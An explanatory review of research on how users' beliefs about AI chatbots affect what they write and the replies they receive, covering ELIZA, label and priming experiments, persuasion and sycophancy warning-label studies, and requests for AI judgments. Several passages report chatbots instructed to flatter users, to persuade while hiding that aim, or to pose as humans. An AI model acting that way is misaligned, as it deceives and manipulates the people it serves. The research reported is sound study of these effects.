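# How users' beliefs about what an AI is change the behaviour they get from it

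## How a belief about an AI can reach the AI's behaviour

Widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer as a helpful assistant would. Users have different ideas about these systems and write to them in different ways. Some type keywords, as they would into a search engine, while others say good morning and thank you. Some ask a chatbot to settle a quarrel with a spouse, and some try to provoke it. Because they write differently, they may get different behaviour from the same program.

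A user's belief about an AI can change its reply only by changing the text the model receives. A language model produces each reply from the conversation so far, usually along with standing instructions from the company that runs the service and sometimes notes saved from earlier conversations. None of this input records what the user privately thinks. Suppose one person believes the system is conscious and another believes it is an elaborate autocomplete, but both type the same words into the same service with the same settings and history. Any given reply is then as likely for one person as for the other. The two replies may still differ, but only because the software usually chooses among likely words partly at random.

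### The three links

A user's belief about an AI affects the messages the user writes (the *first link*). Those messages affect the model's replies (the *second link*), and what the model does in those replies is the *elicited behaviour*. The replies then affect what the user believes next (the *return link*), which shapes the next message.

An invented example shows all of them. A man and a woman each want to leave their jobs without bad feeling. He treats the chatbot as a search box and types "resignation letter two weeks notice template". She treats it as a confidant and writes that she has been dreading this all week, that her manager took a chance on her when nobody else would, and that she doesn't know how to tell her manager. He gets a letter with blanks for the names and dates. She gets some reassurance, a suggestion that she speak to her manager before putting anything in writing,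 and a question about what worries her most. If she had typed the same six words as he did, she would most likely have got the template too. He concludes that the chatbot is a quicker search engine, and his next message is even shorter. She concludes that it understands her, and her next message asks whether she is right to leave at all.

Her message also contained facts that his did not, such as the debt she feels to her manager. The model may have responded to those facts rather than to her tone. A belief about an AI can affect the AI's behaviour by changing what people mention as well as how they phrase it.

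A belief can also change how a user interprets a reply without changing the reply. *From robots to chatbots* (Łukasik and Gut, 2025), a review of research on robots, avatars and chatbots, lists people's prior beliefs about an agent among the factors that may significantly influence how they perceive its behaviour. A user who expects care may find warmth in a sentence that another user finds mechanical. Differences in users' ratings of a chatbot's warmth are therefore not enough to show that it behaved differently.

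### What people take the system to be

The term *user belief* covers what a person thinks the system is and what they think its motives are. Someone who sees it as a tool gives it instructions and expects output. Someone who sees it as a person, because they think a human is typing or that the program has feelings, has reasons to be tactful, explain themselves or hold things back. A user who sees it as an authority may ask what they should do and treat the answer as a ruling. Others see it as a character and regard the assistant's manner as a performance that they can direct, play along with or try to strip away.

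Alongside any of these beliefs, a user may also think that the system cares about them, that it wants to keep them talking for the company's profit, or that it wants nothing at all. People can also differ over who they think is speaking. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave all their participants an identical interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers.

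Some of these beliefs visibly affect the messages people write. In a study of game play that Łukasik and Gut describe, people who regarded an AI partner as a teammate exchanged more strategic messages than people who treated it as a tool. Inferring the belief from the message is harder. Harel and Marron (2023), in *The Human-or-Machine Matter*, report research suggesting that people may be briefer, less polite and readier to swear when writing to a machine than to a human. They add that the reason is unclear. People may think that a machine cannot take offence, or they may simply expect no consequences from being rude to it. Only the first is a belief about what the machine is, but either could produce the same curt message.

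One person can hold several beliefs about an AI at once, and these may conflict. A programmer may call the model a tool, thank it out of habit, and defer to it on a point of law. The oldest well-known chatbot already had users like this.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program had no model of its user and very little of the world. It scanned each sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence against a template for that keyword, and rearranged the pieces (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). Given "It seems that you hate me", it could pick out "you" and "me", discard the opening, and return "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a remark with no content or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

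The best-known set of rules, called DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who turns patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it lets one party appear to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption, and that it sustains the speaker's sense of being understood whether or not it is true.

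Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, reported that he had new users imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend that they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. When they did, ELIZA's responses quickly got worse. This example shows both the first and second links. The pretence led people to write about their feelings and families, and ELIZA had rules for such sentences but few for anything else. Users only had to act as if the program were a psychiatrist; they didn't have to believe it.

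Weizenbaum also gave an early account of how a partner's replies change the speaker's beliefs in turn. A speaker starts with generous assumptions about a conversational partner and keeps them as long as the replies can be made to fit them. A puzzling reply may even raise the speaker's opinion of the partner, if the speaker invents a clever reason for it. When the excuses become too many or contradict each other, the speaker abandons that opinion and forms another, such as that the partner is not so smart after all.

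The most famous reaction to the program came from Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched him work on it for a long time and, he wrote, of course knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum retold the story as one sign of how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program, and wrote that short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) compared the published accounts with archival material. They consider it clear that a secretary used the system. They also found that the famous sample dialogue with a "young lady", whom later writers often confuse with the secretary, exists in several versions and that someone tidied it before publication.

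The story is weak evidence of delusion. It concerns one woman, and the only witness was the program's author. The person she asked to leave was her employer, and anyone might want privacy from an employer while writing about their life, whatever they thought of the program. The story is better evidence that a person can know what a program is and still write to it about private things. The *ELIZA effect* is now the name for the wider tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than they warrant.

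### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested this sort of observation in experiments. In the best known, experienced computer users worked with a computer that tutored them, tested them, and then gave a favourable evaluation of its own performance. The participants then rated the computer, a third of them on that same computer, a third on another across the room, and a third with pencil and paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave clearly higher ratings, much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher is asking. In other experiments people rated a computer more favourably after hearing that it was their teammate, and judged a computer with a female voice more expert on love and relationships than one with a male voice.

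The participants did not think that computers were people, and they denied having been polite. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". On this account, a cue such as language or a voice triggers a habit that people learned with other people, even if they don't believe the machine has feelings. This approach is called *computers are social actors*, or CASA. If it is right, a questionnaire about users' beliefs will miss part of what shapes their messages, because their habits can conflict with their stated beliefs.

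Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, propose a rival view. When Nass began, few people had talked much with machines, but people have since spent years using voice assistants and chatbots. They may have developed separate expectations, or "scripts", for dealing with machines, which they can follow as unthinkingly as the rules for dealing with humans. This theory accommodates findings that fit the older one poorly, such as a study in which children's social responses to robots faded over time. However, it is harder to test until someone specifies what the machine scripts contain.

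The first direct replication of the politeness result, Heyselaar's *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), found no sign that people were polite to the machine. She suggested that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts that explanation and expects the effect to apply to language models, since they are still new. *One size fits all?* (2026) found that people acted less considerately towards robots than towards humans on a psychological test of considerate behaviour, and suggests that robots may no longer count as new. Novelty can explain both the presence and the absence of the effect unless researchers say in advance when a technology stops being new.

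*Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) cites earlier work in which speakers matched their sentence structure to a computer partner's more closely than to a human's, apparently because they thought the computer had limited abilities and needed the help. This finding fits neither the view that people treat machines like people nor the view that they make less effort with machines. Language models write fluently, which ought to weaken the motive to help.

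### Three kinds of evidence

The politeness experiment compared the ratings people gave a computer under different conditions. It had no human partner, so it could not show that people treat a machine as they treat a person. Researchers test that with a *label experiment*, in which they tell participants, at random, that their partner is an AI or a human, and compare what the participants do.

In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) report an unusually well-controlled experiment in which 130 students discussed by text how to rank twelve objects for survival in a desert. Half believed their partner was a computer program, and half believed it was a student in the next room. In fact, everyone received replies from the same prepared table. The software picked each reply based only on the rankings, so nothing a participant typed could change it.

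| | Told "computer program" | Told "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 27.9 | 34.9 |
| Seconds spent per comment | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Statements about the relationship, including hostile ones, per conversation | 2.8 | 11.9 |

The relationship statements included compliments, personal remarks, commands and requests for the partner's opinion. Participants rated the two supposed partners as equally expert, so a difference in perceived competence does not explain the gap. Two coders who did not know which label a participant had received guessed it correctly from the transcripts 78.7 per cent of the time. The belief had therefore altered the text, which is what a language model receives. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) similarly found that participants worked harder to please or engage an interviewer when they thought it was human.

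These results do not refute every claim of the CASA school, since people may show some courtesy to a computer even if they show much more to a person.

A typical problem with label experiments is that the partner may behave differently under the two labels. If a live person or a language model answers freely, participants who write longer and friendlier messages will probably get longer and friendlier replies. After the first exchange, the two groups are having different conversations, and a later difference between them may come from the replies as much as from the label. Shechtman and Horowitz avoided this by using a script, but because their partner could not respond to what people wrote, the experiment could measure the first link but not the second.

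In *priming*, researchers try to change participants' beliefs about a system by describing it to them before they use it. This lets researchers compare beliefs that the words "human" and "AI" don't distinguish. One study that Łukasik and Gut review used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split. A rejection leaves both with nothing. After reading a description of an AI opponent, people made it more generous offers if they perceived it as emotional and intentional. However, participants may not believe the description. If it has no effect, either the belief makes no difference or participants never adopted it, and researchers can tell which only by measuring the belief separately.

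Disbelief is also a problem in label experiments. Shechtman and Horowitz began with 142 students and removed 12 who doubted the label, 10 of whom had been told that their partner was a person. Removing them was reasonable, but it left the "person" group slightly more trusting than random assignment alone would have made it.

The remaining method is to observe real use through conversation logs, surveys or interviews. Unlike in a laboratory scenario, people hold their own beliefs and talk about things that matter to them. But a belief may result from the conversation rather than shape it. Łukasik and Gut report that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who attribute more consciousness to it also report greater benefits to their social lives. The belief may lead people to confide more and so get more comfort, or comforting replies may persuade them that the chatbot is conscious. Researchers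 cannot tell which from a survey taken at one time. Following the same people over time can help. Gambino and colleagues, for example, cite a study in which users had no trust in a smartphone assistant at first but came to trust it over two months of use.

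## The same chatbot described as caring, manipulative or without motives

The study most often cited as evidence that users' beliefs change an AI's behaviour is *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023). Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues described the same mental health chatbot to different people as caring, manipulative or without motives. They concluded that the user and the AI together reinforce the user's idea of the AI over a short conversation. For this feedback loop to exist, the user's belief must affect their messages, the messages must affect the AI's replies, and the replies must strengthen the belief. The experiment gives good evidence that a description changes how people rate a chatbot, but much weaker evidence for the loop.

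### The experiment and its ratings

The researchers randomly gave each of the 310 participants one of three descriptions of the program. As Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* paraphrases them, one described the AI as an ordinary text-completion program with no motives, another described it as trained in empathy, and the third warned that it was manipulative and would act nice only to sell a service. Each participant then chatted with the program for up to about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend for mental health support.

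In the study, 160 participants talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The other 150 talked to a version of Weizenbaum's ELIZA. Within each set, everyone used the same program.

After the chat, participants judged from their own experience what the agent's motive had been, choosing from no motive, caring motives, manipulative or malicious motives, or something else. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88 per cent of those who had read the caring description believed it, as did 79 per cent of those who had read the neutral one, but only 44 per cent of those who had read the warning. Ruby Liu, one of the study's lead authors, suggested that a warning prompts people to form their own opinion.

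Even 44 per cent may be too high. The averages in the supplement to the 2023 paper imply that only about 33 people in the whole study thought the chatbot had manipulative motives, 16 of them with GPT-3 and 17 with ELIZA. Roughly a hundred people had read the warning, so if all 33 were in that group, about a third of the group believed it.

The descriptions nevertheless affected how people rated the GPT-3 chatbot:

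| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | Read "caring" | Read "no motives" | Read "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| The agent is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| It was effective in giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| I would recommend it to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 |

Participants read a randomly assigned description, so these differences are good evidence that the descriptions affected the ratings. The caring description affected more of the ratings than the warning that the chatbot was manipulative. People who read the warning trusted the chatbot less than people who read that it had no motives, but the two groups gave nearly the same ratings for the quality of its advice and whether they would recommend it.

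With ELIZA, the descriptions made no reliable difference to any rating of the agent. Average trust was 1.83 with the caring description, 1.88 with the no-motives description and 2.02 with the warning. Scientific American took the contrast with GPT-3 to suggest that a more complex AI reflects its user more. A simpler explanation is that ELIZA performed too badly for its description to matter. All three groups agreed that it often said things that made no sense, with average ratings above 6 out of 7. Most of its other ratings were close to the bottom of the scale, so a warning could hardly lower them.

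### Kinder replies or kinder readers

Pataranutaporn said in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* that the placebo effect had inspired the study. A sugar pill can help patients who expect it to, and the researchers wondered whether expectations might work similarly with an AI. The comparison is limited because GPT-3's replies depended on what each person typed, while a sugar pill stays the same whatever the patient believes.

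The ratings may therefore be higher partly because people wrote more openly and got kinder replies, and not only because they read ordinary replies more kindly. Agreement that "the agent tried to get to know you" averaged 3.96 among participants who had read the caring description and 2.93 among those who had read that the chatbot had no motives. Perhaps GPT-3 asked the first group more questions, or perhaps they gave it more credit for the questions it asked. Some may also have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. Independent readers could separate these explanations by scoring the chatbot's replies without knowing which description each user had seen.

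### The evidence for a feedback loop

Besides the ratings, the conversations themselves also changed. MIT News reports that they became more positive over time if the user believed the AI was empathetic, and more negative if the user thought it was nefarious. Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, told MIT News that "when the person changes their behavior, that changes the AI, as well".

This claim rests on an analysis of sentiment, or how positive or negative a message's wording is. The researchers scored each message with two standard programs, VADER and TextBlob. They fitted straight lines to the scores over the course of the conversations, one for the users' messages and one for the AI's. A rising line means the wording became more positive.

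The problem is that the sentiment trends in the supplement compare people by the motive they perceived, not by the description they had read. Random assignment made the three description groups alike, on average, before the chat, but it did not do the same for the groups who later chose "caring" or "manipulative" on a questionnaire. Those who chose "manipulative" may have been more suspicious or in a worse mood from the start.

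They may also have chosen that answer because of how the chat went. Suppose someone begins with no view of the chatbot, gets several useless answers, becomes irritated and decides at the end that it was manipulative. The conversation's sentiment falls and the user perceives a bad motive, as the loop would produce, but the user formed that belief only after the sentiment had fallen.

Among people who perceived GPT-3 as manipulative, sentiment fell on both sides of the conversation by both scoring programs' measures, but this group had only about 16 people. The reported p-values (0.0003 to 0.026) match a calculation that treats each of the group's roughly 800 messages as independent. Messages within one conversation resemble each other, so this method overstates the certainty, and a few bitter exchanges could account for much of the trend. The decline was also small. The steepest of the four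 trend lines would fall by about a tenth of a point over 50 messages, on a scale from −1 to 1.

About half of the GPT-3 participants perceived it as caring. The sentiment of these users' messages showed no trend with either sentiment-analysis program. The AI's messages to them became slightly more positive, but only TextBlob's result was statistically significant at the usual threshold. If kinder messages drew kinder replies, which then drew still kinder messages, sentiment should rise on both sides. These users might have written warmly throughout, which a trend line cannot reveal. In that case, their belief would have affected how they wrote without creating a loop that grows stronger as the conversation continues.

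The supplement also compares the length of conversations by the description people had read, which preserves the benefit of random assignment. The averages were 43 messages for the caring description, 45 for no motives and 42 for the warning, a difference well within chance. This does not support the first link, though the descriptions may still have changed what people wrote, since people can write very different things in the same number of messages.

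The experiment shows that a sentence or two about a chatbot's motives can change what people think of it after using it, if the chatbot works reasonably well. It does not show whether the sentences changed what people typed or how GPT-3 replied. Another of Pataranutaporn's remarks, that "a lot of this actually happens in our head", fits the evidence better than the loop does.

GPT-3 is also long superseded, and researchers in 2026 were running comparable experiments on GPT-5.6. Developers now train their models much more heavily to keep a helpful manner, which could make them less likely to become negative when a user does. Newer models also pick up more of what a user implies, so they might respond more to small differences in wording. The size of any effect in GPT-3 is therefore a poor guide to its size in newer models.

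### Telling people that a chatbot wants to change their mind

Later experiments measured the messages themselves and compared them between randomly assigned groups. In one, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. A control group saw no notice. Another group saw a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, which made almost no difference to how much the chatbot persuaded them. A further group saw the same label and a notice quoting the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion and hide this aim.

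Unlike the descriptions in the 2023 experiment, this notice was true. The chatbot's server received no information about which notice a person had seen, so the notice could affect the replies only through what people typed.

Knowing about the instructions roughly halved the chatbot's effect on opinions. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group, by 13.1 points among people who saw only the AI label, and by 6.3 points among people who also knew about the instructions. That last group also rated the conversation as more manipulative and said they argued against the chatbot more in their heads.

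Some of this arguing appeared in participants' messages. Participants had to complete two rounds and could continue for up to six. People who knew about the instructions wrote 3.4 messages on average, against 3.0 in the control group. They were also more likely to use a phrase of open disagreement, such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" (15.5 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent of the control group). Their slightly longer conversations gave them more chances to disagree, but that is unlikely to explain a doubling. This is better evidence for the first link than the 2023 sentiment trends, although most people in every group used none of these phrases.

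The chatbot's individual replies, by contrast, changed little on the measures Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used. The average message was about as long in every group and contained about two factual claims. People who knew about the instructions received more claims in total, about nine per conversation against eight in the control group, because they kept the conversation going. Despite seeing more evidence for the policy, they moved half as far towards it. The notice therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing how people received the arguments, rather than by leading them to draw weaker arguments from the chatbot. We cannot tell from the counts whether the arguments were the same, and a user who raises an objection may well get an answer that other users never see.

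In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found a similar pattern with a different warning. They studied 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, argued against that view over three rounds. Beforehand, some participants read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and the strongest version of this warning added that the head of OpenAI had ties to that party. People who read the strongest version moved 0.86 points towards the economists' view on a five-point scale, 28 per cent less than the 1.20 points for people who read no warning. A general caution that AI systems can be biased made almost no difference.

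The strongest warning also led people to write more and argue more, with little sign that they dismissed the chatbot or put in less effort. To measure argumentativeness, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model read pairs of transcripts and choose the one with the more argumentative human. The transcripts included ChatGPT's replies, so this measure, unlike the word counts, could have been skewed if a combative reply changed how argumentative the human seemed.

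In both experiments, suspicion led participants to engage more with the chatbot rather than give short answers or leave, but they were paid and had to complete a minimum number of rounds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the target of a real campaign could ignore the chatbot. A warning might therefore make conversations longer and more argumentative among those who stay, while reducing the number of people who talk to the chatbot at all.

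### Warning people that a chatbot will flatter them

Those chatbots argued against what many of their users believed, and a warning may work differently when the chatbot agrees with the user. Language models often show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes their answers less accurate. Some legislators have proposed warning labels to address this.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such labels on people who described a real conflict with someone in their lives. The analysis covered 2,610 participants. All talked to the same version of GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI. A third group's banner added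 that the chatbot might agree with them and validate them even when they were wrong. The fourth group saw that warning plus a statement that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, find it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not detectably reduce people's sense that the chatbot understood and cared for them. They also did not reliably change how far people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

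The last result is less firm than the paper's title suggests. Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. The results for both explicit warnings are compatible with a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right, so a modest benefit is still possible. But the results for the warning that mentioned harm to relationships met the standard for ruling out a meaningful improvement in willingness to repair the relationship.

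Ibrahim and colleagues report no analysis of what people typed, and everyone had eight turns. Users who knew about the flattery might have admitted more fault or asked for the other person's point of view. But the chatbot was instructed to side with the user, so such messages were less likely to change its replies than they would be with an ordinary assistant. The study can test whether warnings protect people from a chatbot that always flatters, but not whether forewarned users would get less flattery from a model without that instruction.

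Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the labels left intact. The persuasion experiments point to another possible reason. People who learn that a chatbot is trying to change their mind have a clear reason to resist and can do so by defending a view they already hold, whereas resisting flattery requires them to argue against themselves. No experiment has compared the two kinds of warning using the same model and outcome, so this explanation is a conjecture.

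### Descriptions of an AI as autonomous or sentient

Other descriptions concern what an AI is rather than what it wants. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people in the United States, who read about a fictional office assistant called Corion and answered questions about it and about AI in general. Participants did not exchange messages with Corion, so all the effects were on their opinions.

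Some participants read that Corion was autonomous, meaning it could turn itself on, choose its own goals and act independently. Others read that it was sentient, with sensations, moods and emotions, such as intense pleasure from a cool breeze. Comparison groups read that it lacked these capacities.

Most people accepted what they read about Corion. In the experiment that varied only sentience, people who read that it could feel rated its sentience at 69 out of 100 on average, compared with 6 among those who read that it could not. Opinions about AI in general changed much less. Describing Corion as sentient or as autonomous tended to make people somewhat more willing to say that AIs deserve moral consideration. Describing it as autonomous also made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested this, while describing it as sentient did so in only one of three.

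Beliefs about Corion's sentience and its autonomy were hard to change separately. People who read only that Corion was sentient rated it about 37 points more autonomous than people who read that it was not. Describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience by about 30 points. When Pauketat and colleagues described both capacities, so that some people read that Corion had feelings but no independence, these side effects became much smaller but did not disappear. If people who read that a chatbot has feelings then write to it more politely, they might be sparing its feelings, or they might be responding to their new belief that it can act on its own.

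## What people ask of an adviser labelled AI or human

The persuasion experiments mostly measured how much people argued with a chatbot. People's beliefs about an AI may also change what they ask it to do. Someone choosing between two jobs can ask a chatbot what each field pays, ask for the arguments on both sides, or ask which job to take. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how often people ask an AI to settle such questions for them, and whether they do so more when they think their adviser is an AI.

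### Oracle messages and their alternatives

An *oracle message* asks the AI to supply a judgment, decision or script on a subjective personal question. The name comes from the oracle at Delphi, which ancient Greeks consulted about their affairs. Cheng and colleagues divided these questions into four tasks and described two roles that a user can give the AI in each. In the oracle role the AI settles the matter, and in the alternative role it helps the user to settle it. The examples are theirs:

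| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging what is right or appropriate | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | Strategist: "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
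| Expressing oneself to others | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Can you make my email more concise" |

The typology leaves out factual questions, coding, fiction and business writing. It also leaves out messages that only reveal something about the writer, such as "I am feeling sad", because the text doesn't show whether the writer wants advice.

Someone can send an oracle message without regarding the AI as an authority. They might ask whether to go to a party as idly as they would toss a coin, then ignore the answer. People also tend to phrase some kinds of request as oracle messages. In two public collections of real chatbot conversations, more than 90 per cent of requests about understanding people or judging conduct were oracle messages, compared with about 45 per cent of requests about choosing what to do. Even someone who wants to hear several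 possible readings of a text message will probably just ask what it means.

Cheng and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label hundreds of thousands of messages. They gave it definitions and examples of the eight roles, and it assigned each message one role or none. Two expert annotators then independently labelled 219 messages, and each agreed with the model on a little over 70 per cent of them. The model had labelled 120 of these as some kind of oracle message, and each annotator agreed on 94 of the 120. The model did worst with the interpreter role, which it gave to 30 messages. One annotator agreed on 9 of those and the other on 14. The overall counts of oracle messages are therefore more reliable than the counts of interpreter messages.

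### The label experiment

In August 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered label experiment with 520 people in the United States. Each participant picked one of twelve situations, such as having a job offer or having lost touch with someone, and described a decision of their own that fitted it. Participants recorded which way they were leaning and wrote an opening message before learning whether their partner was an AI or another participant. The two then talked for six to eight turns.

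The 266 people in the AI group each talked to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, chosen at random. The 254 people in the "human" group also each talked to one of these models, but the model was instructed to act as a human participant, and its messages arrived after varying delays.

| | Partner labelled AI | Partner labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle messages, as a share of all messages | 20.0% | 11.1% |
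| Requests for a decision, as a share of all messages | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| Participants who sent at least one oracle message | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| Participants who sent at least two | 38.3% | 20.5% |
| Oracle messages, as a share of second messages only | 16.9% | 7.9% |

Requests for a decision account for about two thirds of the gap, probably because every participant had come to discuss a decision.

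This experiment has the usual problem of label experiments, since the two groups had different partners as well as different labels. A model posing as a stranger on a survey site will not write as it normally does. It may describe a personal life, give opinions unprompted, or show less knowledge. Any of these could lead people to ask it for fewer decisions, whatever they believed it was. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this in their warning-label experiment by changing only the banner above the chat. Cheng and colleagues could not simply do the same, because a chatbot writing in its usual style would have had trouble passing for a person.

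They therefore compared the participants' second messages too. The opening message could hardly differ between the groups, because people wrote it before they saw the label and more than 90 per cent sent it unedited. By the second message they had seen the label and just one reply. Oracle messages were still about twice as common in the AI group, so the gap does not depend on long conversations diverging. But that reply came from a model that was either acting as a human or not, and a single reply can change what someone asks next.

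Another version of the experiment could remove this problem for the second message. The opening message doesn't depend on the label, so one model could answer it without being told whom to imitate, and the researchers could show that answer to both groups under different labels. The answer would have to be one that people would accept from either an AI or a human.

Of the 254 people in the "human" group, 68 found it somewhat or very unbelievable that their partner was human. The difference in oracle messages remained after Cheng and colleagues excluded those 68 people.

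People may also ask for the same help in different words. It is natural to ask a stranger "what would you do?", which a judge might read as curiosity about the stranger rather than a request for a decision.

### An experiment with real human advisers

An experiment with real people as the human advisers gives the result some support. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with GPT-5.5 and others with another participant. The researchers truthfully told everyone which adviser they had.

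People asked the AI more questions about the charity and the ethics of the choice, and asked it for advice more often. Maier and colleagues counted "what would you do in this situation?" as an open request for a decision, so that wording does not explain the difference in their study.

Using real people made the labels true but the partners even less alike. GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, and the human advisers wrote 65. The humans were also less likely to offer facts or give reasons, and people have little reason to ask another question after a short, uninformed answer. Only 64 per cent of the people with a human adviser believed the adviser was human, even though the researchers had assured them of this. Maier and colleagues repeated their analysis of donations and ratings with only the people who believed this, but did not do the same for the questions people asked.

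Both experiments found a gap in requests in the same direction, even though their partners differed for opposite reasons. In one, a model imitated a person, and in the other, people behaved as they normally do. The label therefore probably accounts for part of the gap. How large a part is unknown, because in both experiments the two groups received different replies.

The AI did not have more influence in either case, even though people asked it for more. People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no adviser, but these differences could be due to chance. In the label experiment, people moved about equally far from their original leaning whether they thought their partner was an AI or a human. Those who sent at least one oracle message moved further than those who sent none, but they may have been more undecided at the start,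 which would explain both why they asked and why they moved further.

GPT-5.5's advice did depend on the conversation. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to it directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. When it talked with participants, who already had an amount in mind, the figures it named averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' figures. Maier and colleagues conclude that it accommodated what users said they wanted, which is an instance of the second link.

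### Warm metaphors and oracle messages

To explain why people might ask an AI to decide more often than they ask a person, Cheng and colleagues point to earlier research in which people expected AI to be more objective and more often correct than humans. If that is the reason, people who picture AI as a cold and exact instrument should send it the most oracle messages.

They sent fewer. Before the conversation, each person in the AI group gave a metaphor for AI and explained it. A judge model scored the metaphors from 1 to 5 for warmth, meaning how caring they made AI seem, and separately for positivity. An increase of one standard deviation in warmth was associated with 55 per cent higher odds of sending at least one oracle message, and the same increase in positivity with 34 per cent higher odds. When Cheng and colleagues excluded requests for writing and editing, the increase in odds for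 warmth fell to 43 per cent and the association with positivity was no longer statistically significant.

This is hard to reconcile with the label result, because people usually associate warmth with other people, yet the partner labelled human received fewer oracle messages. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people now see AI as both warm and competent, and that this encourages them to hand over personal questions. *From tools to thieves* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the public metaphors for AI it collected scored positively on both qualities. One respondent compared AI to a wise old friend who "knows a lot and can give very helpful advice". But the judge in the label experiment did not score competence, so that experiment cannot show that the combination matters.

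It also cannot show that warmth causes the requests, because participants chose their own metaphors. Someone who has had good advice from a chatbot may both describe it warmly and ask it for more. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) avoids this problem by priming participants with one of several metaphors for an AI travel assistant, each chosen for high or low warmth and competence. Nobody has yet used that method to count oracle messages.

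The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the "human" in the label experiment was an anonymous stranger with no claim to expertise. It can feel awkward to ask a stranger to make one's decisions, and a close friend might receive as many oracle messages as an AI does, or more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) asked 228 people to describe a situation they wanted advice on and rate how much various kinds of support would matter to them from either an AI or someone close to them. People wanted emotional support much more from the person, wanted certainty about what to do next somewhat more from the person, and valued information about equally from both. If people look to those close to them for certainty, an AI that seems like a friend should draw more requests for it than one that seems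 like an instrument. On this reading, the label experiment shows that people prefer an AI's verdict to a stranger's, but is weak evidence of how AI compares with the people they know.

### How the model's behaviour changes the requests

The model's behaviour can also affect how often people send oracle messages. The evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial on the effects of sycophancy, which randomly assigned people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views, the challenging version questioned them, and the balanced version offered several perspectives without taking a side. Over twelve sessions, participants chose from a list of sixteen personal topics about actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and discussed them with the chatbot. The chatbot kept no memory between sessions.

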